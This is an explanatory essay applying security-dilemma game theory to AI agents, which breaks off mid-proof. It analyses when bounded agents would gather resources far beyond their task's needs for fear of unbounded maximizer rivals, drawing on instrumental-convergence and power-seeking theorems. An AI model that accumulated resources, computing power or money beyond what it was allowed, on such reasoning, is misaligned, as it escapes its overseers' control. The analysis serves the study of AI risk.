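# How a few unbounded maximizers among AI agents change the incentives of bounded ones

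## Why would an AI agent with limited goals want more than it needs?

An AI agent is a software system that plans and acts to pursue a goal with little human supervision. It needs resources such as computing power, money and electricity. An agent that keeps a company's accounts needs a fixed amount of computing power, while one that seeks the highest possible return on investments can always use more. When both kinds operate side by side and cannot be sure which kind they face, the agent with the limited goal may gather far more than its task requires, to protect the resources it does need. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem for decades among states, where a few aggressive governments, or even the suspicion of them, can lead peaceful ones to arm. Hardly anyone has studied it among AI agents, so applying the theory to them is an inference.

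### Two kinds of agent

Decision theorists describe what an agent wants with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. The agent then chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities. Let r be the resources that an agent holds. An *unbounded maximizer* always values more resources, however much it already holds, and the simplest utility function for it is

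U(r) = r.

A *bounded agent* has a goal that a limited amount of resources fully meets, provided the agent can keep them. If that amount is k, a simple utility function is

V(r) = min(r, k) / k,

which rises to 1 when the agent holds k units and stays flat from there on.

An agent is an unbounded maximizer if its utility never stops rising, even if that utility has a ceiling. For example, r/(r + 1) never exceeds 1 but rises with every unit of r, so an agent with that utility function is an unbounded maximizer, though it would risk little for the ten-thousandth unit. The utility functions of bounded agents and unbounded maximizers are both idealizations. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) cautions that it may not be obvious that artificial agents have goals and optimize them in this way.

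A bounded agent that already holds the k units it wants gains nothing directly from a billion more. But it can't be certain that it will still hold them when it needs them. If it will end up with either k units or nothing, its expected utility equals the probability that it keeps k, so anything that raises this probability has some value to it. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the standard example. An agent that has met its goal of making 32 paperclips can still use extra resources to check, repeatedly, that there are really 32 and that each meets the specification. Each test adds less than the one before, but as long as testing has no downside and no other action offers more, the agent keeps testing and acquiring the means to test.

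### Accidents and rivals

An accident may destroy what a bounded agent holds, or a rival may take it. Backup systems protect against the first and perimeter defenses against the second. Bostrom lists both as uses for surplus resources, but the amount an agent needs of each is calculated differently.

A hypothetical agent needs one working store of 10 units. Each store has a 0.1 probability of being destroyed by accident, independently of the others. The agent can build spTare stores, but each one lowers its utility by 0.005, on a scale where meeting the goal is worth 1. With one store it succeeds with probability 0.9. A second raises that to 0.99 and a third to 0.999. A fourth would add only 0.0009, less than the 0.005 lost by building it, so the agent stops at three stores, or 30 units. Even if the loss per spare fell five-thousandfold, to one millionth, the agent would stop at six stores.

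An agent has reason to store more when a rival takes everything from any agent weaker than itself and leaves the others alone. If the rival holds 400 units, an agent with 39 stores loses them all, while an agent with 40 keeps them. The fortieth store is almost worthless as insurance against accidents, but it is now worth nearly the whole goal. Building up to 40 stores uses up 0.195 of the goal's value, which leaves the agent about 0.8 where it would otherwise have nothing. If the rival grows to 1,000 units, matching it is still worthwhile. The agent gives up only beyond 200 stores, where building them would use up the goal's entire value. If each store used up only a millionth of that value, the limit would be about a million stores. Making stores easier to build therefore greatly increases the number worth holding against a rival but barely changes the number worth holding against accidents.

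This second kind of gathering is *defensive accumulation*, in which an agent collects resources that its goal does not require in order to protect that goal from rivals. The example is crude because it assumes the agent is safe only if it matches its rival unit for unit. If protecting resources takes fewer resources than seizing them, a smaller holding would be enough. Defending against rivals still differs in kind from preparing for accidents, because a rival can respond to the agent's preparations with more of its own, whereas preparing for accidents does not make them more frequent.

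An agent that gathers resources as insurance can still end up gathering a great deal if acquiring them takes almost no effort. Bostrom expects mature technology to make this possible. Once a machine can travel through space and build copies of itself, one launch could eventually bring in a large part of the reachable universe. On his account, even an agent that cared only about its home planet would then have reason to gather more, despite steeply falling returns. The claim that agents soon have enough insurance therefore applies only when acquiring more still takes noticeable effort.

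### Instrumental convergence and its critics

Bostrom's example illustrates a more general idea that writers on AI risk have long used to explain why a machine might seek power. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom turned this into the *instrumental convergence thesis*: some intermediate goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. His candidates include self-preservation, protection of one's goals from alteration, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. For example, more computers would be useful both to an agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi and to one that wants to make paperclips,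 even though their final goals have nothing in common.

It is a long way from there to dangerous power-seeking. The link holds only for agents whose final goals are large enough in scale to benefit from great power, and which follow the reasoning even where it leads to extreme results. Carlsmith, in an essay on when an AI system would seek power against its makers' wishes, adds a condition of time: a system that must finish a coding task within ten minutes may have no time to break into extra computers, however useful they would be. He also objects to arguments that stop at the discovery of *some* incentive. Whether seizing power is rational depends on how content the agent is with its best alternative, how much it wants the prize, how much it dislikes the steps on the way, and how bad failure would be. On that scheme a bounded agent with secure holdings looks safe, because it is already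 content and the prize offers it almost nothing. A rival that threatens the holdings makes the peaceful alternative worse. (Carlsmith does not apply his scheme to this case.)

Thorstad, who has pressed this criticism hardest, separates three claims that tend to be conflated in the thesis. The first is that certain things would help agents reach their goals. The second is that agents will pursue those things. This does not follow from the first, because agents have several goals at once. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. The third is that agents will pursue those things to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Only the third claim supports the fear of catastrophe, and he finds no good informal or formal argument for it.

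The formal arguments are theorems about simplified agents. Thorstad (2024) examined two of them in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. In the first, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, a superintelligent agent divides its resources among regions of the universe. It strips a region it does not care about of resources if that yields something useful elsewhere, and it strips a region it does care about if the gain elsewhere is large enough. Thorstad replies that designers could give a high weight to the region where humans live.

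The second theorem, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, concerns an agent in a network of states, each of which carries a reward. The power of a state is roughly the best result the agent can reach from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have. Turner and colleagues prove that if one state offers a copy of all the options that another offers, and more besides, it gives more power under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. A machine that is switched off can only stay off, so switching off is a poor move for most reward functions. In reply, Thorstad replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. By the same theorem, most agents would now choose to enter the network. Defenders of the argument could say that a clever agent would see through the trick, but then counting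 reward functions no longer predicts what clever agents do. Or they could accept the result, but then adding such a network would be an easy way to remove the danger.

Thorstad also mentions a bounded utility function as a remedy, which makes it less attractive to take from one region for the sake of another. A bounded agent applies this remedy more strongly, since its utility goes completely flat. But both theorems describe a single decision-maker, with no second agent of comparable strength that might take what the first one holds. They therefore don't show whether the remedy would still work if there were such an agent.

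Other philosophers have asked how much of the thesis is true. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what rationality alone would favour if an agent's desires were picked at random. He finds only biases, including one towards leaving less to chance and one towards preserving the agent's existing desires. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic and concludes that the thesis contains at least an element of truth. He adds that it may be of little use for prediction, because one often cannot tell which of two options gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. It predicts better for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Carlsmith makes the related point that a system that could easily take over the world would hardly need to weigh the consequences of failure.

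Most of this dispute doesn't affect the case for defensive accumulation. The critics ask whether an agent's own goals would drive it towards great power, and a bounded agent's goals need not. Defensive accumulation requires only that the agent prefer keeping its k units to losing them and that another agent might take them. Thorstad's point about competing goals still applies, since an agent with strong scruples may refuse to accumulate at others' expense even when that would protect it. Bostrom left the question of rivals open in 2012. Most of his argument concerns an agent without serious competitors, and he wrote that for agents unsure whether they have any, strategic considerations complicate the thesis "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend".

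### The security dilemma

Scholars of war have taken this problem further using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A player's *type* is what it knows about itself that others do not, such as whether its goal is bounded. Its *best response* is the choice that serves it best given what it expects the others to do. In an *equilibrium*, every player's choice is a best response to the others' choices. When types are hidden, each type's choice must be a best response given its beliefs about the types it may meet.

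In each of the two games that matter most here, two agents choose at the same time whether to accumulate or hold back. The numbers are illustrative payoffs to one of the agents.

| Own choice and rival's choice | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Accumulate while the rival holds back | 2 | 4 |
| Both accumulate | 1 | 1 |
| Hold back while the rival accumulates | 0 | 0 |

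The two games differ only in the second row. In the prisoner's dilemma, accumulating gives an agent a higher payoff whatever its rival does, so both accumulate and each gets 1, though each would have got 3 if both had held back. An unbounded maximizer can easily face payoffs like these, because it gains from a rival's restraint. The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. In this game, each agent's best response is to do what the other does, so both holding back and both accumulating are equilibria, and both agents are better off in the first. Two bounded agents are in this position, because neither wants the other's resources and each would hold back if it could count on the other to do so. With these payoffs, an agent that thinks its rival is more likely than not to accumulate does better by accumulating too.

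The *security dilemma* arises because preparations for defence can look like preparations for attack. *Causes of War*, by the economists Baliga and Sjöström (2024), describes it for states. A security seeker, a state that wants only to keep what it has, is the counterpart of a bounded agent. It makes military preparations out of caution, but its neighbour, also a security seeker, may see them as a threat and respond with preparations of its own, or even strike first. A state can try to stop this escalation by visibly not mobilizing, but if the neighbour is in fact aggressive, that restraint may end in disaster.

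Baliga and Sjöström note that scholars often cite the outbreak of the First World War as an example, arguing that each power mobilized in July and August 1914 because it feared that waiting would let the enemy land a decisive first blow. They also note that the historian Fritz Fischer disagreed. He argued that Germany wanted to expand its territory and commerce, which would make it closer to a maximizer. If historians with access to archives can disagree about a government's aims decades later, its neighbours had little chance of determining them in a few weeks. This work isn't about AI agents, but it applies to them to the extent that they, too, can take resources from one another, gain by moving early, and fail to recognize one another's goals.

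### Few maximizers, many suspects

Hobbes gave an early statement of the problem in *De Cive* (English text, 1651). He held that people distrust and dread one another unless fear of some common power restrains them, and he expected readers to object that this makes everyone out to be wicked. He replied that the wicked might well be fewer than the righteous, but "because we cannot distinguish them, there is a necessity of suspecting", and so even the most honest must arm and strike first. As evidence, he noted that countries at peace with their neighbours still guard their frontiers and wall their towns. Even in well-governed states, where the law punishes offenders, travellers carry swords, and householders lock their doors against fellow subjects and their chests against servants.

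As Baliga and Sjöström read Hobbes, most people would choose peace if they were assured that others would stay peaceful, but they lack that assurance. Baliga and Sjöström stress that this is not a prisoner's dilemma. In their model, fear can under some conditions spread until every state attacks, even when very few states would attack regardless of what others do.

Hobbes's argument depends on the difference between the *share*, which is the true fraction of unbounded maximizers in a population of agents, and the *belief p*, which is the probability that one agent gives to a particular rival being a maximizer. Agents act on p. In the earlier example of the agent with its stores, suppose that maximizers rob anyone weaker and bounded agents rob no one. If the agent puts p at zero, it holds 30 units, however large its rival. At p = 0.01 it is worth matching a rival's holdings up to 50 units,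 and at p = 0.1 up to 230. The share doesn't enter that calculation, so agents that all put p at 0.1 would build up as if one rival in ten were a maximizer, even in a population with none. If a third of the population were maximizers whom everyone could recognize on sight, the bounded agents would still have to guard against that third, but not against one another.

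## What does a bounded agent do when a rival might be a maximizer?

An agent that suspects a rival of being a maximizer can make two opposite mistakes. It may gather resources against a harmless rival, which wastes effort and may frighten the rival into doing the same. Or it may hold back against a rival that then takes everything. The political scientists Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd have worked out when a peaceful state should run each risk. Both write about states, so wherever their results are applied to AI agents below, that is an inference.

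### Glaser's theory

Glaser (2010), in *Rational Theory of International Politics*, argues that the strategy a rational state should choose depends on three kinds of variables. The first is the state's *motives*, which may be to seek security or, if it is greedy, to expand even when it is secure. The second is the *material variables*, which determine what the state can do by force. These include its power relative to its rival's and the *offense-defense balance*, which is the cost of taking resources compared with the cost of protecting them. The third is the *information variables*, which are what the state and its rival each know about the other's motives.

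Glaser argues that under some conditions, a state that cares only about its own security does better by cooperating with other states, even though no government stands above them. He was writing against *realists*, scholars who explain international politics by the struggle among states for power and security. Many of them hold that the lack of a higher authority, which they call anarchy, forces even peaceful great powers to seek security at one another's expense.

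Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) examines the security dilemma, building on work by the political scientist Robert Jervis. If a state arms against a greedy rival, the dilemma matters little, since the rival would have armed anyway and a stronger opponent may deter it. If the rival wants only security, the state's weapons give it a new reason to arm, and the state that armed first may end up poorer and no safer. Competition is therefore the better choice when attack is easy and the rival is probably greedy, while restraint is better when defence is easy and the rival is probably peaceful.

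What a country should do depends heavily on its guess about whether its rival is greedy or insecure. *Fear Factor* (Glaser, 2024) describes the standard advice for facing a greedy state, which is to deter it by building up military strength, showing resolve and using economic and political pressure to weaken it. Against an insecure state, the same measures may feed the fear that made it dangerous.

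Glaser (2003), in *Structural Realism in a more complex world*, gave an example of how much information can matter. After the Cold War no other state was nearly as powerful as the United States, yet Japan and the major powers of Western Europe did not arm against it. Glaser thought this was because they were confident it had no hostile aims toward them. He argued that a more unified Europe would have had the resources to match the United States, and strong reasons to try if it had believed that the Americans wanted to control it. China was less sure of American aims and was building up its forces, though not on a massive scale. The example isn't conclusive, because Glaser also gave a second explanation, which he thought reinforced the first. The American lead may have been so large that other states saw no hope of closing it.

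A government more easily overlooks what its rival knows about the government's motives, since it usually takes its own good intentions for granted. Glaser (2011) concluded that the United States and China could potentially end up in armed conflict even if each wanted only to defend itself. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, give an example. At a security conference in 2022, the American defence secretary said that his country's policy on Taiwan had not changed but China's had. The Chinese defence minister replied that Taiwanese separatists and outside forces were changing the status quo. Each government saw itself as defending the existing arrangement and could not understand why the other felt threatened.

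### Kydd's trust game

Glaser's argument is mostly verbal, and it doesn't settle which consideration matters more when attack is easy but the rival is probably peaceful. Kydd turned the problem into a game, which makes it possible to calculate an answer. The game in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) has two sides, each either a security seeker or greedy, and each side knows only its own type.

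In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) match these types to the two earlier games. Two security seekers are in a stag hunt, while a greedy side has the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma and never cooperates in a single-round game. A security seeker therefore doesn't know which game it is in. Kydd defines *trust* as the probability it assigns to the other side being a security seeker. It cooperates only if its trust exceeds a minimum level, which depends on what it stands to gain and lose.

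A bounded agent can calculate that level from three quantities. Let c be the loss from accumulating itself, d the loss from holding back while a rival accumulates, and µ the gain from accumulating while a rival holds back. If the payoff is 0 when both agents hold back, one agent's payoffs are as follows.

| Own choice and rival's choice | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 |
| Accumulate while the rival holds back | µ − c |
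| Both accumulate | −c |
| Hold back while the rival accumulates | −d |

For a bounded agent, µ is smaller than c, so it does better to hold back when its rival does, but c is smaller than d, so it does better to accumulate when its rival does. For a maximizer, c is also smaller than d, but µ is larger than c because it wants what its rival has. It therefore accumulates whatever it expects its rival to do.

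Suppose a bounded agent gives probability p to its rival being a maximizer, and expects the rival to hold back if it is bounded. An agent that accumulates pays c in every case and gains µ with probability 1 − p. Its expected payoff is

(1 − p)µ − c.

An agent that holds back loses d with probability p, so its expected payoff is

−pd.

Accumulating is better when (1 − p)µ − c is greater than −pd. Collecting the terms that contain p gives p(d − µ) > c − µ, so the agent accumulates if

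p > (c − µ)/(d − µ).

The expression on the right is the *threshold*, the level of suspicion above which a bounded agent accumulates even if it expects every other bounded agent to hold back. Trust is 1 − p, so Kydd's minimum trust is 1 minus the threshold. If an agent has no use for its rival's resources, it is natural to assume that µ is zero, and the threshold is then c/d.

With c = 1 and µ = 0, the threshold is 5% if d is 20. An agent that could lose twenty times what it gives up by accumulating will therefore hold back only if it is at least 95% sure that its rival is bounded. If d is 200, the threshold is 0.5% and the agent needs to be at least 99.5% sure. The threshold is one half in the stag hunt in the earlier table, which has c = 2, d = 3 and µ = 1, and in Yoder and Haynes's illustration of Kydd's game, which uses the same values. It is this high because those payoffs make the loss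 from misplaced restraint only slightly larger than the loss from arming. A reader who knew the security dilemma only from such examples would get the impression that peaceful agents need a lot of suspicion before they arm.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky get the same result using a different payoff scale, on which mutual restraint is worth 1 and mutual conflict 0. Their cutoff is (1 − g)/(1 − g + l), where g is the gain from moving aggressively against a peaceful opponent and l is the loss from being peaceful against an aggressive one. Substituting µ/c for g and (d − c)/c for l gives the threshold above.

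### What raises and lowers the threshold

Only the ratios between c, d and µ matter, so c, the cost of accumulating, can stay at 1 while d and µ vary. The table shows some hypothetical cases, and c also rises in the last row.

| Situation | c | d | µ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back risks a large loss | 1 | 20 | 0 | 5% |
| Holding back risks the loss of nearly everything | 1 | 200 | 0 | 0.5% |
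| Cheap defence limits the loss | 1 | 4 | 0 | 25% |
| Accumulating brings an advantage over a peaceful rival | 1 | 20 | 0.5 | 2.6% |
| Rivals match each other over several rounds | 3 | 20 | 0 | 15% |

The risk of total loss lowers the threshold because it increases d. An agent can recover from misjudging a rival that could take only a tenth of what it holds, but if the rival could take everything, including the means to recover, the agent has to treat even a slim chance that the rival is a maximizer as a serious danger.

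If protecting resources takes far fewer resources than seizing them, an agent that held back can stop most attacks with its ordinary holdings. It then loses little by having trusted the wrong rival, so d falls and the threshold rises. But the same technology may also reduce the resources needed for extra protection, which lowers c and pulls the threshold back down. If c and d both fall by half, the threshold doesn't move. Easier defence therefore encourages restraint only when it reduces d by a larger proportion than c.

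The gain µ is the quantity readers are most likely to misjudge, because a bounded agent may value an advantage over its rival even if it doesn't want the rival's resources for their own sake. For example, a weakened rival could not threaten it later. As µ approaches c, the threshold approaches zero. With c = 1, d = 20 and µ = 0.9, the threshold is about 0.5%, the same as if µ were zero and the possible loss d were 200. An agent with modest goals would then behave much like a maximizer, because striking early is such a good way to stay safe.

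Glaser's argument, by contrast, favors restraint. If the rival sees the agent accumulating and does the same, the agent gains no advantage and µ drops to zero. The agent may then have to accumulate again to keep up, and it should include those later rounds in c. In the last row of the table, they triple c, which raises the threshold from 5% to 15%. An agent that ignores how its rival will respond therefore underestimates the case for holding back.

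The formula also fits the earlier example of the agent with its stores. That agent would keep three stores if accidents were the only risk, and each further store uses up 0.005 of the goal's value. Matching a rival that holds 400 units takes 40 stores, which leaves the agent about 0.18 worse off than it would be with three stores and a harmless rival, so c is about 0.18. An unprepared agent would lose nearly the whole goal to a maximizer, so d is about 1. The threshold is therefore about 18%. If each store used up only a millionth of the goal's value, the threshold would be about 0.003%, or one chance in 30,000.

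For a bounded agent, d can't exceed the value of its whole goal, so a very low threshold usually comes from a very small c. Some AI agents may have a very small c because they can acquire resources with little effort. Bostrom expected mature technology to make acquisition nearly effortless, and under the formula an agent with that technology would accumulate resources at the slightest suspicion that a rival is a maximizer. Nobody has measured c, d or µ for real AI agents, so it is too early to say whether their thresholds are closer to 18% or to 0.003%.

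### Low suspicion permits restraint but doesn't guarantee it

An agent whose p is below the threshold will hold back if it expects other bounded agents to hold back, but nothing in the game makes it expect that. If it expects them to accumulate, it loses c by accumulating and d by holding back, so universal accumulation is an equilibrium whenever c is less than d, no matter how small p is. Even two bounded agents that are each certain the other is bounded can both accumulate, because each expects the other to.

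Kydd leaves this equilibrium out of his analysis, and Yoder and Haynes follow him. Their reason is that players who trust each other would hardly settle on mutual defection when mutual cooperation pays both of them more. This is plausible for governments that can talk and have dealt with one another for decades. It is less obviously true of AI agents that meet once and share no conventions. It is also less convincing when d is large. With c = 1, d = 20 and µ = 0, an agent should accumulate if it sees more than a 5% chance that its rival will accumulate *for any reason*, and the rival's own nervousness is such a reason. (If agents also differ in their costs, nervousness of this kind can spread from the most fearful agents to the rest.)

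Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that the restrained equilibrium exists only if neither side's suspicion is above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5% and both agents are bounded. Agent A is certain that B is bounded, but B thinks there is a 10% chance that A is a maximizer, so B accumulates. If A knows what B believes, it can predict this, and so it accumulates as well. An agent therefore needs to consider what its rival believes about it as well as what it believes about its rival, which is why Glaser includes the rival's knowledge among his information variables.

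That reputation may be undeserved. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that their analysis holds whether the level of suspicion is the true chance of facing an aggressive type or only what the other side believes, provided both sides know what it is. Among people, suspicion can long outlast its causes. They cite research by Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon, who found that people from African ethnic groups that slave traders raided heavily are less trusting today.

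The outlook is better when one agent moves first and the other can see what it did, a case Acemoglu and Wolitzky also analyse. Suppose a bounded agent goes first and holds back. By assumption a maximizer never does so, so the second agent knows that the first is bounded. If the second agent is also bounded, it holds back too. The first agent then has to worry only that the second may be a maximizer, because the second agent's suspicions no longer matter. If p is below c/d and the second agent always sees the first agent's move correctly, the equilibrium in which bounded agents all accumulate disappears, and low suspicion leads to restraint.

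Mistakes in observation quickly weaken this result. Let q be the probability that the second agent mistakes restraint for accumulation and responds by accumulating. In the present notation, and with µ at zero, Acemoglu and Wolitzky's condition for the first agent to be sure to hold back is that p is below

(c − qd)/(d − qd).

With c = 1 and d = 20, an error rate of 1% reduces this level from 5% to 4%, and an error rate of 5% reduces it to zero. With d = 200, an error rate of 0.5% is enough to reduce it to zero. So when the possible loss is very large, it isn't enough for the agents to be confident of each other's goals, and they also have to observe each other's behaviour almost perfectly.

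The result also depends on maximizers never holding back. A maximizer that expected to meet the same rival again might show restraint at first to look harmless. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, examined when a peaceful state can make sacrifices large enough to distinguish it from such a pretender.

### Is a small chance of greed enough?

Realists have argued for decades about how much trouble a few greedy states can cause. The threshold formula helps show what each side needs to assume.

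John Mearsheimer is the best-known *offensive realist*. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's summary, his assumptions include that states can never be certain of one another's intentions, that survival is the main goal of great powers, and that great powers act rationally. He concludes that great powers will fear one another, rely on themselves and maximize their power. Yoder and Haynes describe the offensive realist position more starkly, as the claim that a state must act as if it were certain that others are hostile, however unlikely the hostility is.

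The conclusion doesn't follow from these assumptions. If a state can never be certain about its rivals, p is above zero, but a security seeker has to arm only if p is above the threshold. If µ is zero and the chance of a greedy rival is one in a thousand, d must be more than a thousand times c. For *any* chance to be enough, arming would have to cost nothing, the possible loss would have to be infinite, or the advantage from arming first would have to cover its whole cost. Mearsheimer's emphasis on survival is a good reason to think that d is large. But states pay heavily for their armies, and a small chance is enough only if c is tiny compared with d. His conclusion is more convincing for agents that give up almost nothing by accumulating, like the agent whose stores each used up a millionth of its goal. It may fit some AI agents better than it fits states, although Mearsheimer makes no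 such claim.

Randall Schweller objected from nearly the opposite side in *Neorealism's Status Quo Bias* (1996). Kenneth Waltz had held that war can arise even if every state seeks only its own safety. Schweller argued that theories like Waltz's leave out the states that cause conflict, and that without greedy states there is little of it to explain. Yoder and Haynes cite him for the related point that if states had full information about one another's intentions, only hostile states with incompatible goals would compete.

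The formula supports part of this. If p is zero for everyone, and everyone knows it, no bounded agent has to accumulate out of fear of maximizers. Agents could still get stuck in the equilibrium where all accumulate because each expects the others to, but this would be a coordination failure that brief communication might fix. The formula doesn't support the step from "there are no greedy states" to "there is nothing to fear", because the share of greedy states can be zero while p is well above the threshold.

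Glaser gives an answer along these lines in his 2003 article. He accepts that rational states which want only security would never compete or fight if it weren't for the security dilemma, and he argues that uncertainty about motives is an essential part of that dilemma. Security seekers can therefore compete or fight even if no greedy states exist, because they cannot rule them out. Glaser includes greed among the motives in his theory but leaves open where it comes from. He describes structural realism, the tradition on which he builds, as taking states' motives as given, and he thinks a more complete theory would explain them. In fairness to Schweller, this answer concedes something, because security seekers would have little reason to suspect a state of greed if nobody had ever met a greedy one.

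Kydd concluded from one of his models that conflicts between peaceful states are probably a small proportion of all conflicts, especially as information improves. He accordingly interpreted the origins of the Cold War as a security-minded United States responding to a Soviet Union that may well have been expansionist.

That conclusion depends on the two sides learning something about each other before they choose. In the simple game above, where they learn nothing, the outcome changes abruptly at the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5% and every agent's p equals the true share of maximizers. If the share is 4%, bounded agents can hold back, and every conflict involves at least one maximizer. If the share is 6%, every agent accumulates. About 88% of pairs then consist of two bounded agents (0.94 × 0.94), so most of the accumulation takes place between agents that had no reason for conflict.

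Acemoglu and Wolitzky also doubt that tragedies are always rare. In their models of repeated encounters, two peaceful sides eventually learn to trust each other if both know when one has misread the other. But if a side cannot tell that it has been misread, a single error can start a conflict that never ends. They find that tragic conflict can remain fairly likely even as the chance of an error in any one encounter approaches zero.

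*Defensive realists*, among them Glaser, hold that the answer depends on conditions. Glaser's 2003 article contrasts the two camps' recommended policies towards China. Offensive realists wanted to slow China's economic growth and prolong its military inferiority, while defensive realists wanted the United States to limit its deployment of missile defences, among other restraints.

The formula supports the defensive realists on the general point, since the answer changes with c, d, µ and p, but it doesn't show that their optimism is justified. They would also have to show that suspicion usually stays below the threshold on both sides, and that states then manage to settle on restraint. A defensive realist who believed that attack was easy, defeat was final and arming was cheap would give much the same advice as Mearsheimer. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also see much common ground between the camps,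 because Mearsheimer too regards it as a tragedy that competition can force conflict on states that would prefer peace.

### Two states, two types, two actions

The political scientist James Fearon's 2011 comment on Glaser's book is titled *Two States, Two Types, Two Actions*. Acemoglu and Wolitzky recommend it as a constructive critique of simplifying assumptions like those in their own game. Each simplification in the title affects how far the threshold can guide a bounded agent.

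A model with only two actions doesn't let an agent build a moderate reserve. In practice, an agent could add a few stores, watch what its rival does and then decide whether to add more. In the model from Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), states choose how much to arm, and arming is wasteful even without uncertainty about motives. With more than two agents, a bounded agent may have to fear several rivals at once, or may find allies against one of them.

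A model with only two types leaves out every rival between the extremes. One agent might want ten times what it now holds and no more. Another might be a cautious maximizer that stays peaceful as long as its neighbours are well defended. Glaser's advice to deter greedy states makes sense only if some of them can be deterred, whereas the greedy type in the trust game accumulates no matter what. If a rival might be deterred, a bounded agent should use the formula with the probability that the rival will accumulate, which may be well below the probability that it is a maximizer.

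## Can a very small share of maximizers make everyone accumulate?

In Kydd's game all security seekers have the same costs, so they all tolerate the same amount of suspicion. If greedy states are rare enough, every security seeker can hold back. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) lets the cost of arming vary from state to state and assumes that each state knows only its own cost. It finds that, for some distributions of these costs, any chance of meeting an aggressive state, however small, makes every state arm.

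Their reasoning comes from Thomas Schelling's work on surprise attack and also applies to bank runs. A depositor who doesn't need his money will leave it in the bank if other depositors do. But a few may need cash urgently and withdraw it, which gives the most nervous of the others a reason to withdraw too. Slightly calmer depositors can foresee this, so they have more to fear than the few urgent withdrawals, and the run can spread to people who would never have started it. Applying a model of states to AI agents is again an inference.

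### Agents with different costs

The payoffs are the same as in the trust game: 0 if both agents hold back, −c if both accumulate, µ − c for accumulating while the rival holds back, and −d for holding back while the rival accumulates. The loss d and the gain µ are the same for everyone, but each agent has its own cost c, drawn independently of its rival's and lying between 0 and some maximum below d. F(c) is the probability that an agent's cost is c or less. Both agents know F, d and µ, but neither knows the other's cost.

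A share F(µ) of agents have a cost below µ. These *dominant strategy types* accumulate no matter what they expect their rival to do. All the others are in a stag hunt and would hold back if they were sure their rival would. Even dominant strategy types would rather both sides held back than both accumulated, because they would save the cost. So if everyone accumulates, everyone is worse off than if no one did.

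An unbounded maximizer will usually be a dominant strategy type. Baliga and Sjöström point out that c can be the cost of arming minus any private benefit a state gets from it, and a maximizer's appetite for resources would lower its c. But a bounded agent whose cost of accumulating is close to zero may also have a c below µ. A population with no maximizers can therefore still contain dominant strategy types.

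Let p be the probability that an agent gives to its rival accumulating. By the earlier threshold formula, rearranged, the agent accumulates if

c ≤ (1 − p)µ + pd.

Here p covers accumulation for any reason, including fear. An agent can't infer its rival's cost from its own, so all agents have the same p and the same right-hand side. If accumulating is worthwhile for one agent, it is also worthwhile for every agent with a lower cost. The agents with the lowest costs therefore need the least fear to start accumulating.

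### How 1.25% becomes 100%

In a hypothetical example, d is 10, µ is 0.1, and costs are spread uniformly from 0 to 8. The 1.25% of agents with costs below 0.1 are dominant strategy types. Every agent can work this out, so they all put p at 1.25% or more. At p = 1.25%, the right-hand side of the formula is 0.9875 × 0.1 + 0.0125 × 10, or about 0.22. Agents with costs between 0.1 and 0.22 therefore accumulate too, which brings the share to 2.8%. Every agent can work this out as well, so p rises again.

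| Round of reasoning | Agents accumulate if their cost is below | Share that accumulates |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 1.25% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 2.8% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 4.7% |
| 3 | 0.57 | 7.1% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 10.0% |
| 9 | 3.13 | 39.1% |
| 13 | 7.90 | 98.7% |
| 14 | no limit | 100% |

This process is *contagion*, in which agents accumulate because they expect slightly more fearful agents to do so. In the example, each round adds about 24% more agents than the round before, until all of them accumulate. The rounds are steps in the agents' reasoning before either of them acts. Even an agent with a cost of 8 ends up accumulating, although it knows there is only a 1.25% chance that its rival is a dominant strategy type.

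Even if µ is so small that only one agent in a million is a dominant strategy type, contagion still reaches everyone, though it takes 55 rounds instead of 14. An equilibrium in which everyone holds back exists again only if µ is exactly zero, because then nobody starts the contagion.

Real agents might not think 55 steps ahead, or might not trust their rivals to do the same. Agents that stopped after four steps would reach 10% in the original example but only about eight in a million in the other, so through this kind of reasoning, a tiny share of maximizers is dangerous only if agents think very far ahead. The same sequence may also unfold without deep reasoning if agents repeatedly meet new rivals and respond each time to the amount of accumulation they last saw.

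### The multiplier condition

Whether contagion reaches everyone depends on F. Baliga and Sjöström's *multiplier condition* is that

F(c)d ≥ c

for every c from zero to the maximum. Dividing by d gives F(c) ≥ c/d, and c/d is the earlier threshold for an agent with cost c when µ is zero. The condition therefore requires that, for every agent, the share of agents with costs no higher than its own be at least as large as its threshold. For example, an agent with a cost of 4 has a threshold of 40%, and in the uniform example half of all agents have lower costs. That agent will accumulate if it expects all of them to.

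Their Theorem 1 has two parts. If the multiplier condition holds, then for any µ above zero there is exactly one equilibrium, in which every agent accumulates. If the condition fails, then for small enough µ there is also an equilibrium in which some agents hold back.

The proof of the first part starts from the fact that universal accumulation is always an equilibrium, because every agent's cost is below d. Suppose there were another equilibrium, in which some agents held back. Each side would then have a cutoff, accumulating if its cost was below that level and holding back if it was above. Call the lower of the two cutoffs x and the higher y. An agent whose cost is exactly x must be indifferent between its two choices. Its rival accumulates with probability F(y), so

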